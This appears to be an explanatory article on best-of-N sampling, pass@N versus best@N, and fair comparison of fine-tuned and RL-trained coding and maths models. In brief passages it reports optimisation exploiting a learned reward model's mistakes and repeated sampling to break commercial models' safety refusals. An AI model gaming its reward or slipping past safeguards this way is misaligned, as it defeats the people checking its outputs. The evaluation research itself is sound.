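# Best-of-N sampling and fair comparison of supervised fine-tuned models with RL-trained agents

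## One attempt, N attempts and the best of N

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model attempts the same task N times, and a separate procedure picks one result to submit. The method suits coding and mathematics, where checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one. It also makes models hard to compare, because you can't tell from a score alone whether the model made one attempt per task or 500.

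A table in *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, February 2025) compares models' scores on SWE-bench Verified without stating how many attempts each model made. The benchmark is a set of 500 real GitHub issues that a model must resolve by editing the project's code. SWE-Fixer-72B, trained to imitate example solutions, scored 30.2%, and Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 41.0%. *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) later reprinted both scores and specified that SWE-Fixer's came from one attempt per issue and Llama3-SWE-RL's from the best of 500 attempts per issue.

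Wei and colleagues did describe the 500 candidates in their evaluation set-up, and they also published what happens with fewer. With 20 candidates per issue their model scored 33.6%. So a lead of nearly eleven points shrinks to about three before anyone asks which training method is better. (The two models also began from different starting models and ran inside different software, so even the three points don't settle much.)

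### What SFT and RL do to a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning and RL both adjust those probabilities, but they use different training material.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example solutions. For a task $x$ with an example solution $y^*$, training raises the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, would write that solution:

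$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)} \, \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The examples used in SFT often come from a stronger model. For instance, SWE-Fixer's training data included outputs of a proprietary model. An SFT model learns to predict existing solutions one token at a time, and its training doesn't test whether the model's own attempts would work.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from those attempts. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the cycle for reasoning models: sample several answers to each question, shift the weights towards the correct ones, and repeat. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to task $x$, the aim is

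$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \, r(x,y)$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, this formula gives the model's average success rate on a single attempt. A model that gets one answer right in a hundred therefore scores only 0.01 higher than a model that gets none right. Ordinary RL trains for this one-attempt score. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) instead replaces the average reward with the expected best reward among k samples, which also keeps the model's outputs more varied. The reward can also be something other than right or wrong. Wei and colleagues rewarded each patch (a set of code edits) for its textual similarity to the patch that the human developers had merged, and gave −1 for a badly formatted one.

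SFT and RL overlap somewhat. In rejection sampling, developers collect a model's own successful attempts and run ordinary SFT on them. Zeng and colleagues count this as a basic form of RL.

### Attempts, trajectories and chance

The same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next because the software running it usually samples each token at random from the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. Above zero, two runs will usually differ at some token, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, they can produce quite different results.

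A model's per-task success rate, p, is its chance of solving a given task on one attempt, and it varies widely between tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three example problems on which a 12-billion-parameter model had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Repeated attempts make little difference on the first problem but a large difference on the other two. Lambert notes that RL learns nothing from a task that the starting model always or never solves, because all the attempts earn the same reward.

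An agent's attempt can take many turns. In the simple coding agent of *CodeWalk* (2026), each turn is one call to the model followed by one shell command. The model might open a file, run a test, read the error, edit a line and run the test again. The whole sequence of turns, up to the final submission, is a trajectory, and one trajectory counts as one attempt. Chance can affect a long attempt more than a short one, because one different command early on changes everything the model reads afterwards.

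Some coding systems are pipelines rather than agents, with stages that people fix in advance. Llama3-SWE-RL ran in a pipeline that finds the relevant files, writes the edit, then tests and ranks the candidates. Each of its 500 attempts per issue was one edit. Zeng and colleagues point out that an agent's attempt takes more compute because it is a full trajectory with many interactions. The same N therefore means different amounts of compute for an agent and a pipeline.

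### Three scores for one model

How many attempts a model gets, and who chooses among them, gives three scores:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves, on average, with a single attempt at each. It equals the mean of p over all the tasks.
- pass@N is the share of tasks for which at least one of N attempts is correct. Nobody has to find the correct one; the score assumes a perfect judge. (Many papers write k for N.)
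- best@N is the share of tasks that the model solves when a selector picks one of its N attempts without seeing the answer. The selector might be a vote among the attempts, a set of tests that a model has written, or a second model that grades them.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported all three measures for one model on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the one sample of the 100 to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. The gap between 44.5% and 77.5% comes entirely from problems where this rule chose an incorrect sample although a correct one was available.

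Chen and colleagues did much to establish pass@k as a measure for code generation, though they credit the idea to earlier work. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into programs and searched among the translations for one that passed the given test cases. The top translation alone succeeded 25.6% of the time, while a search with a budget of 100 compilations succeeded 44.7% of the time. The search could run the test cases, so it could identify a program that passed. A user who has decisive tests can likewise achieve the pass@N success rate in practice by running them on N samples.

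Users usually have no tests to identify a correct attempt among N. Chen and colleagues gave the example of an autocomplete tool, which has no unit tests to run and should show only one suggestion. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified copy that situation by hiding their tests. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a small model produces eight independent trajectories per task, and the selector never has access to hidden-test results. The paper treats "oracle best-of-k" (another name for pass@N) as a measure of coverage, "not a deployable selection rule".

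For the same attempts, best@N can't exceed pass@N, because a selector can only succeed if at least one attempt is correct. If the selector picks at random, best@N equals pass@1 on average. A useful selector gives a best@N between pass@1 and pass@N, and a bad one can give a best@N below pass@1.

Wei and colleagues could label a choice among 500 candidates "pass@1" because SWE-bench's grader receives and tests only one patch per issue. The number is a fair pass@1 for the complete system, which includes the model, 500 samples, generated tests and ranking. For the model alone, it is best@500, as Zeng and colleagues called it. The pass@1 label isn't false, but it doesn't make clear whether the number describes the system or the model alone.

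A score reported for one attempt can include retries. Zeng and colleagues let their "greedy" runs resample up to five times until the patch had valid syntax. The best temperature can also depend on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures give more varied attempts. Using one temperature for both the one-attempt and N-attempt scores probably puts a model at a disadvantage on one of them.

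### Four pairings

With an SFT model on one side and an RL model on the other, there are four ways to hand out attempts.

| SFT model | RL model | Question the pairing can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 1 attempt | Which weights do better on one try? |
| N attempts | N attempts | By pass@N: which model can reach more tasks? By best@N: which works better with this selector? |
| N attempts | 1 attempt | Is the SFT model plus a selector a better system to deploy than the RL model alone? |
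| 1 attempt | N attempts | Is the RL model plus a selector a better system to deploy than the SFT model alone? |

Comparing one attempt from each model is the natural way to test training, provided everything else is the same. Wei and colleagues also ran a version of this test, in which they trained an SFT model and an RL model from the same starting model, gave both the correct files to edit, and took one greedy edit from each. The SFT model solved 29.6% and the RL model 34.8%. That gap of about five points is much better evidence about RL than the eleven-point gap in their main table.

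The surrounding software has to match too, so leaderboard scores usually can't be compared at face value. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the SWE-bench Verified entries it examines as system configurations, some of which generate several candidates and select among them. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate "Bash Only" view, in which every model runs in the same minimal agent so that the comparison is between models.

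Giving two models N attempts each can reverse their ranking from one attempt each. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used RL to further train a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had already been through instruction tuning, a form of SFT. On a set of programming-contest problems, its pass@1 rose from 0.211 to 0.257, while its pass@128 fell from 0.541 to 0.516. RL made the model more reliable on a single attempt but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve in 128. Whether that is progress depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether the user can recognise a correct one.

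Because of that last condition, pass@N and best@N shouldn't be used interchangeably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* because they wanted to know which problems a model could solve at all, and a selector might hide that ability by missing a correct answer. They say they don't use pass@k to judge practical usefulness. For someone choosing a model to deploy, a correct answer is useless if the selector discards it.

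Comparing one model's single attempt with another model's N attempts is mostly an unfair test of training, but it is informative when the model with one attempt wins. That model would also have won one against one, assuming the other side's selector is no worse than chance. For example, Zeng and colleagues found that a single greedy attempt by their RL model beat the best of 30 samples from their SFT model. If the model with N attempts wins, as in the table that opened this section, we can infer very little about the weights, since the extra attempts might account for the whole difference.

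Comparing one model's best of N attempts with another model's single attempt is legitimate as a test of systems, because a deployed model can be run more than once. The comparison should then include the compute used by the extra attempts and the selector.

### Why anyone sets best-of-N against RL

Best-of-N sampling can be compared with RL fine-tuning because both use a score to get better answers from the same starting model. Lambert notes that best-of-N often serves as a baseline for RL methods even though it doesn't change the model, and Bagirov and colleagues call it a popular alternative to RL fine-tuning. RL uses the score to adjust the model's weights, which takes extra compute during training, while best-of-N takes extra compute on every task because it generates and scores N answers each time.

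In *SWE-RL*, training ran for 1,600 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 819,000 attempts. One evaluation on 500 issues, with 500 candidates each, took 250,000, so a little over three such evaluations sample as many patches as the entire RL run. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the compute for updating weights during training and running tests during selection. If an RL run uses T attempts and lets its users skip best-of-N, it saves N − 1 attempts per task and makes up for the training attempts after T/(N − 1) tasks. For 819,000 attempts, that is about 43,000 tasks against best-of-20 and about 1,600 against best-of-500.

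This calculation assumes that one attempt by the RL model matches the best of N from the other model, and that an attempt takes the same compute before and after RL. The second assumption is doubtful. Lambert observes that heavy RL training often leads models to write more tokens per response, so a single attempt already includes some of the extra compute that best-of-N would have visibly used on separate attempts. Lambert adds that controlling scores for the number of tokens is important but "not yet common practice".

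People also combine training with best-of-N sampling. Bagirov and colleagues cite several projects that train a model to imitate its own best-of-N output, so that one attempt does roughly as well as the best of many, and the extra compute is used in training instead of at test time. Llama3-SWE-RL instead used RL during training and still sampled 500 candidates at test time.

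## How success rates change with N

Two things determine a model's pass@N: the number of attempts and the success rate p on each task. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Averaging over the M tasks in a benchmark gives

$$\text{pass@}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

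With N = 1 this is the mean of p, which is pass@1. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the formula assumes fresh attempts with a fixed p. It doesn't cover a model that reads its own failed attempt, or the resulting error message, before trying again. (An agent may do this inside one trajectory, which still counts as one attempt.)

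How much extra attempts help depends on p, the success rate of a single attempt. With p = 0.9, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 99%, and later attempts add almost nothing. With p = 0.2, eight attempts raise it from 20% to 83%. With p = 0.01, eight attempts raise it to only 7.7%, and reaching 50% takes 69.

This makes pass@1 a poor guide to pass@N. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 30%. The first has p = 0.3 on every task, so its pass@8 is 94%. The second always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@8 is still 30%. For a given pass@1, spreading p more widely across tasks lowers pass@N. (This is Jensen's inequality. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises, so its average over scattered values of p is lower than its value at the average p.)

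Differences in problem difficulty can make pass@N much lower than the average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the model's average success rate per attempt was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a pass@10 of 96%. The measured success rates on each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

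### Why the last tasks take so long

On a single task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, since each new attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The average of this chance over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Large Language Monkeys* by sampling up to 10,000 answers per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17% of MATH problems unsolved after 100 samples and 1.6% after 10,000. If p had been 0.27 on every problem, practically none would have remained unsolved after 100 samples.

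Brown and colleagues found similarly gradual growth on most of their five task sets. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one agent trajectory per issue to 56% with 250. For many models, pass@N grew by roughly the same number of points each time N was multiplied by a constant. They fitted the curves with

$$\text{pass@}N \approx \exp(aN^{b})$$

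where a and b are constants (both negative) for each model and benchmark. The fit was loose in places, most clearly on formal mathematical proofs.

Why should a pile of exponential curves average out to something so slow? Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to the tasks with very small p. The simplest case is a benchmark on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after N attempts is then

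$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

If the probability p of solving a task in one attempt is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across tasks, nine independent attempts per task leave an average of 10% of tasks unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If p were 0.5 on every task, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%.

More generally, suppose that near zero the density of tasks with success rate p behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to $e^{-Np}$, so the share still unsolved at large N is about

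$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. This is a power law: halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many attempts. That means twice as many if b = 1, four times as many if b = 0.5 and about ten times as many if b = 0.3. (The b here is positive, and corresponds to −b in Brown and colleagues' formula.) Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the link also runs the other way, under mild conditions. If a benchmark's average follows a power law, its tasks must have this kind of tail near p = 0.

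Tests of the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems supported both halves of the explanation. The curve for each individual problem was exponential, while the average followed a power law. The same was true of repeated attempts to get commercial models to answer harmful requests, where one success is enough to break the safeguard. The one exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average rose faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there were no nearly hopeless prompts to slow the average down.

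The tasks that matter most in a comparison depend on N. Once N is much larger than 1/p, where p is the chance that a single sample solves the task, the task is almost certain to be solved and raising p further has almost no effect. A comparison at N = 1 therefore mostly reflects tasks that the models solve fairly often, while a comparison at N = 1,000 mostly reflects tasks where p is around one in a thousand or lower. Training can easily improve performance on the more frequently solved tasks while reducing it on the rarely solved ones.

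### One hundred tasks and three models

An invented benchmark of 100 tasks shows how this affects a comparison of SFT with RL. The SFT model's per-sample success rate p is 0.9 on 20 easy tasks, 0.2 on 60 medium-difficulty tasks and 0 on 20 impossible tasks.

RL model A raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 on 25 of the middling tasks and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has p = 0.9 on 45 tasks, 0.2 on 35 and 0 on 20. RL model B makes the same improvement on those 25 tasks, but its p falls to 0 on the other 35 middling tasks, so it has p = 0.9 on 45 tasks and 0 on 55.

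| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@8 | pass@16 | Success on all 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0% | 41.4% | 49.3% | 69.9% | 78.3% | 8.6% |
| RL model A | 47.5% | 57.2% | 62.0% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 19.4% |
| RL model B | 40.5% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 19.4% |

Model A does at least as well as the SFT model on every task and has a higher overall success rate at every matched N. Its lead shrinks from 17.5 points at N = 1 to 4.2 at N = 8 because the SFT model eventually solves the same tasks through repeated attempts, and both success rates approach 80% as N grows. If the SFT model gets eight attempts and model A gets one, the SFT model looks better, at 69.9% to 47.5%, but only because it gets more attempts.

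Model B leads the SFT model by 10.5 points at N = 1 and by about 3 at N = 2, but it is behind from N = 3 and trails by 25 points at N = 8. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for pass@N curves that cross like this after RL. It describes RL as polarising success rates, pushing some towards certainty and reducing others. The coding model that Bagirov and colleagues trained shows a much milder case of the same pattern, with a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@128. How often public RL-trained models show it would have to be measured.

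An imperfect selector would lower the eight-attempt scores, and not necessarily by the same amount for each model.

The last column of the table gives the opposite measure, the share of tasks on which all N attempts succeed. It is the average of p^N, and it suits someone running a model unattended many times on the same kind of task, where even one failure is a serious problem. Only tasks with high p add much to this average. A task with p = 0.9 has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row, while a task with p = 0.2 has about a 3 in a million chance. The two RL models therefore tie at 19.4%, more than twice the SFT model's 8.6%. The 35 tasks that separate model A from model B hardly count here, although they almost entirely determine the results at pass@8.

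When the per-attempt success rate p varies between tasks, one model can lead another on pass@N, which requires at least one success in N attempts, but trail it at the same N on the all-attempts score, which requires every attempt to succeed. More attempts raise pass@N and lower the all-attempts score, and pass@1 lies between the two.

### Estimating pass@N from recorded attempts

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator runs n attempts on a task and counts c correct ones. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but this underestimates pass@N on average, because c/n scatters around the true p and scatter lowers the result. Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator avoids the problem:

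$$\widehat{\text{pass@}N} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{N}}{\binom{n}{N}}$$

Pass@N can be estimated from n recorded attempts as one minus the share of all possible ways to pick N of them that contain only failures. If a model succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Using the observed success rate p = 0.2 in 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 67.2%. Averaging the estimate over tasks gives the benchmark score.

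The estimator works only when n is at least N, as Kazdan and colleagues note. At N = n, it is the fraction of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. The gap between two models is then the number of tasks that only the first solved minus the number that only the second solved, divided by the total number of tasks. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, uses this to explain why a pass@N plot is so noisy at its right-hand end, where the gap can depend on a handful of tasks.

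Estimating success rates for N larger than n requires a guess about the tail, usually made by fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes and extending it. Kazdan and colleagues criticise this method partly because the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and partly because a power law may only set in at values of N larger than the evaluator can sample. They instead fitted a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) to the success counts, and gave more attempts to the hardest tasks. When checked against 10,000 real samples per problem, their forecasts were as good as or better than those of earlier methods throughout.

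No fitting method can fully make up for missing samples, though. Yang compares two tasks, one with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.00001. In 256 attempts, each has more than a 77% chance of producing no successes, so they usually look the same. In 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second a 4% chance. Yang fitted a statistical model to 256 attempts per problem and used it to predict the gap between five trained models and their common starting model at N = 4,096. The predictions got the direction wrong for two of the five, although their error ranges were wide enough to include the right answer. A claim about pass@1,000 needs close to 1,000 attempts per task.

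### How often two curves can cross

Model B's curve crosses the SFT model's curve once. There is a limit on how many times any two curves can cross, and so on how many times the better model can change as N grows. This limit depends only on how p is distributed in each model.

Let $F_{\text{SFT}}(u)$ be the share of tasks on which the SFT model's success rate is at most u, and define $F_{\text{RL}}(u)$ in the same way. Integration by parts turns the difference between the two pass@N scores into

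$$\text{pass@}N_{\text{RL}} - \text{pass@}N_{\text{SFT}} = N\int_0^1 (1-u)^{N-1}\left[F_{\text{SFT}}(u)-F_{\text{RL}}(u)\right]du$$

The weight $(1-u)^{N-1}$ depends on N, but the bracket doesn't. As N grows, the weight concentrates on values of u closer to zero. Yang and Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, separately proved that the difference in pass@N can't change sign more often than the bracket does. RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a test suite. Both results rely on a theorem of Samuel Karlin's about weights of this type.

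The case of one sign change needs no special theorem. Suppose the bracket is negative below some value $u_0$ and positive above it, which means that RL has left more tasks with a very low p but has also made more tasks reliable. Divide the integral by $(1-u_0)^{N-1}$, which is positive and so doesn't affect the sign. The weight is now

$$\left(\frac{1-u}{1-u_0}\right)^{N-1}$$

As N increases, this grows below $u_0$ and shrinks above it, so the negative part gets more weight and the positive part gets less. The total can only fall, so once the RL model's success rate is lower than the fine-tuned model's, it stays lower at every larger N.

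In the 100-task example, the bracket for model A is 0 below u = 0.2 and 0.25 between 0.2 and 0.9. It never changes sign, so model A never falls behind. For model B, the bracket is −0.35 below 0.2 and 0.25 between 0.2 and 0.9. It changes sign once, so there can be at most one crossover, and one does occur.

The bound holds for any two models on the same tasks, however they were trained, and can be used to quickly check an evaluation log. If the RL model leads at N = 1 but has more tasks with p at or close to zero, the curves must cross at some N, though perhaps one too large to matter. Liu showed that the bound is tight by constructing pairs of distributions whose curves cross anywhere from one to six times. If RL lowers p on every task that started below some success rate and raises it on every task that started above, the bracket changes sign only once, so the curves can cross at most once.

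### Best-of-N as a policy

Best-of-N is easier to compare with RL if we treat it as a model in its own right. It produces each possible answer with some probability, and researchers call this new distribution over answers the best-of-N policy.

If answers are scored only as right or wrong and the selector uses that score, best-of-N multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exactly $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$ and that of each wrong answer by $(1-p)^{N-1}$, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct. With p = 0.2 and N = 8, each correct answer becomes 4.2 times as likely, and each wrong answer keeps 21% of its old probability. The proportions among the correct answers stay the same, and an answer that the model never writes still has probability zero. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) uses this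 formula to train models specifically for best-of-N.

The standard measure of how far a new distribution q has moved from the original π is the KL divergence, the average of log(q/π) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-N

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\,\|\,\pi) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

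with natural logarithms. This is about 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Earlier papers had used the right-hand side as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. However large N gets, the divergence stays below log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit.

The formula also overstates the divergence on any task with a right-or-wrong score. With p = 0.2 and N = 8, the true divergence is 0.92, and however large N gets, it can't exceed log 5, or 1.61, the value at which the selected answer is always right. The formula is nearly exact when the score ranks every answer differently and each answer is so improbable that N samples rarely contain the same one twice. Long free-form text with a graded score meets these conditions much better than a pass-or-fail test does.

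RL can use the same measure as a penalty. KL-regularised RL maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best possible RL model is therefore the starting model with its answers reweighted, and a smaller β favors high-reward answers more strongly. Best-of-N also reweights the starting model's answers, so we can compare the two methods by how closely their weights agree.

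For a right-or-wrong reward on a single task, best-of-N sampling and RL can produce exactly the same distribution. The RL solution above multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by $e^{1/\beta}$. With p = 0.2, best-of-8 multiplies the odds by 19.8, so one attempt from an ideal RL model with β of about 0.33 would have the same distribution as the starting model's best of eight attempts.

The RL model's single attempt can match best-of-8 exactly on one task and differ from it on most of the benchmark. The RL model multiplies the odds of success by 19.8 on every task, while the factor for best-of-8 depends on p and is only about 8.3 when p = 0.01. On such a task, the RL model's single attempt would succeed 16.7% of the time, and best-of-8 would succeed 7.7% of the time. A task with p = 0 stays at 0 under both.

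### When one RL attempt equals N samples

Several papers prove more general versions of the equivalence, each under its own assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024; a different Yang from the one above) shows that, as answers get longer, best-of-N with N = e^Δ becomes equivalent to the best model that RL could reach within a KL budget Δ.

The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of the ones before it, and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token. Neither assumption holds for real language models. The budget also has to grow in proportion to the length of the answer, so N grows exponentially with length. In the paper's example, a budget of 0.11 per token over ten tokens corresponds to N of about 3. Over 1,000 tokens, the same budget per token would require N = e^110, far too many samples to draw.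 *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence still holds when each token can depend on earlier ones, as in a Markov chain.

Gui and colleagues (2024) instead assumed that each individual answer has a tiny probability. Under this assumption, according to Beirami and colleagues, best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, which is how often its answer beats one from the original model. Building on that work, Chow and colleagues approximate best-of-N as the original model reweighted by $e^{\lambda_N Q}$, where Q is an answer's chance of scoring at least as well as a random answer from the model. The strength λ_N rises with N, roughly in proportion when N is large.

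*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar formula with the raw reward in place of the win rate, under what it describes as strong assumptions. In that formula, the strength grows only with the square root of log N. The two formulas are compatible because they measure reward on different scales, but the difference is a reason not to quote one general rate for converting samples into RL. The scale also affects how good best-of-N looks. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N is statistically suboptimal for expected reward in general. For win rate, which includes right-or-wrong rewards as a special case, it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that only sample from a model and score the results.

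The bigger problem is that these proofs compare best-of-N with an ideal RL solution, which actual training may not reach. With a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal solution raises p on every task where p is between 0 and 1, so it would lead the starting model at every finite N, with no crossover. If a crossover does occur, the trained model must differ from the ideal solution.

Liu attributes this to one network having to serve all tasks. If every task had its own model, ideal training would never lower any p. In Liu's account, a model instead shares a set of strategies across tasks, and RL shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average.

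A model might have two strategies for a set of 60 tasks, one that solves 50 of them and another that solves only the other 10. If it uses each strategy half the time, its success rate per attempt is p = 0.5 on every task. If RL moves it to using the first strategy 90% of the time, p rises to 0.9 on the 50 tasks and falls to 0.1 on the other 10. With one attempt per task, the average number of tasks solved rises from 30 to 46. With four attempts per task, the average number solved at least once falls from about 56 to about 53.

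Liu proved that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of tasks, raising pass@1 by shifting probability between strategies must lower p on some tasks. The "no free lunch" conclusion depends on that condition. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every task, shifting probability to it doesn't lower p on any task, and a model like A in the 100-task example is possible. Even when p falls on some tasks, the curves may not cross if p doesn't fall on the hardest ones. The theorem doesn't show which of these cases applies to a particular RL run.

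*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early experiment, also found a large gap between real RL and the ideal. It started with GPT-3 models trained with SFT on human-written examples, then improved their outputs with either RL or best-of-N, scored in both cases by a learned reward model. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences, making it possible to see when a better score from the learned model stopped meaning a better answer.

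With both best-of-N and RL, the gold score rose and then fell as the optimisation began to exploit the learned judge's mistakes. For the same progress, RL had a much larger KL divergence from the starting model. Best-of-N's divergence grew with log N, while RL's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and RL reached a higher peak.

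"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a formula for the best-of-N divergence that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. The true divergence may be lower, which would make RL look even less efficient by comparison. Most of the paper's RL runs had no KL penalty, so the comparison is evidence about how RL behaved in practice in 2022, not a test of the theory.

If one attempt by the RL model equaled M samples from the other model on every task, its failure rate on each task would be (1 − p)^M, where p is the other model's success rate per sample. N attempts by the RL model would then match MN samples from the other model at every N. Brown and colleagues found a pattern consistent with such a constant rate. Within one family of models, the pass@N curves had similar shapes when N was plotted on a logarithmic axis and differed mainly by a sideways shift, which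 is equivalent to multiplying N by a constant. But they compared models of different sizes and levels of fine-tuning, and didn't isolate the effect of RL.

In the 100-task example, the number of SFT attempts needed per attempt by the other model varies. The SFT model needs three attempts to beat one by model A but only 11 to match eight, where a constant three-to-one ratio would require about 24. Three attempts by the SFT model are enough to beat any number by model B.

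## What a selector does to the result

Pass@N is a ceiling that a deployed system reaches only if its selector picks a correct attempt every time one exists.

Developers could reach the best-of-N ceiling on SWE-bench Verified by running the benchmark's hidden tests on all N candidates and submitting one that passed. But this would use the answer key, and they couldn't select candidates this way for a new issue that came without tests.

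Choosing the correct attempt is much harder without an answer key. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled attempts from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found at least one correct attempt for 98.9% of the tasks. But an ordinary language-model judge gave both attempts in a pair the same score 27% of the time. Their improved method scored a successful attempt above a failed one in about 78% of pairs. At that accuracy, the only correct attempt among eight would rank first about 42% of the time, if the scores of right and wrong attempts follow two bell curves of equal width.

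### A formula for an imperfect verifier

A verifier is a selector that judges each attempt separately, for example by running tests or asking a second model. Suppose it accepts correct attempts at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. The system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, and fails if none are accepted.

Suppose an attempt at a task is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct attempts with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Then the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted is a = tp, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = a + f(1 − p).

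Picking at random among the accepted attempts is the same as going through all N in random order and submitting the first one that the verifier accepts. There is at least one accepted attempt with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the verified success rate:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and S_N approaches a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted attempt is correct.

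A model with p = 0.3 on every task and a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 give a = 0.27 and s = 0.41. Pass@8 is 94.2%, but S_8 is 64.9%, and its limit as N grows is 65.9%. An RL model with p = 0.7 would do better in one attempt than this system would with any number of attempts.

The result is sensitive to f. Here p is still 0.3 and t is still 0.9:

| Wrong attempts accepted (f) | S_8 | Limit | Attempts needed to reach 70% |
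|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 100% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 83.7% | 88.5% | 5 |
| 0.10 | 76.6% | 79.4% | 6 |
| 0.15 | 70.3% | 72.0% | 8 |
| 0.20 | 64.9% | 65.9% | never |

The last column is the exchange rate, the smallest N at which best-of-N from this model matches one attempt by the RL model. It depends on the verifier as well as the two models. With a slightly worse verifier, a model that needed eight samples to match one RL attempt may not match it with any number of samples.

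With one attempt, S_1 is a, or 27%, which is worse than the 30% the model gets with no verifier, because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct attempts and there is no other attempt to submit. A system that submits an attempt even when the verifier rejects them all recovers those three points, but by N = 8 this fallback adds less than a tenth of a point.

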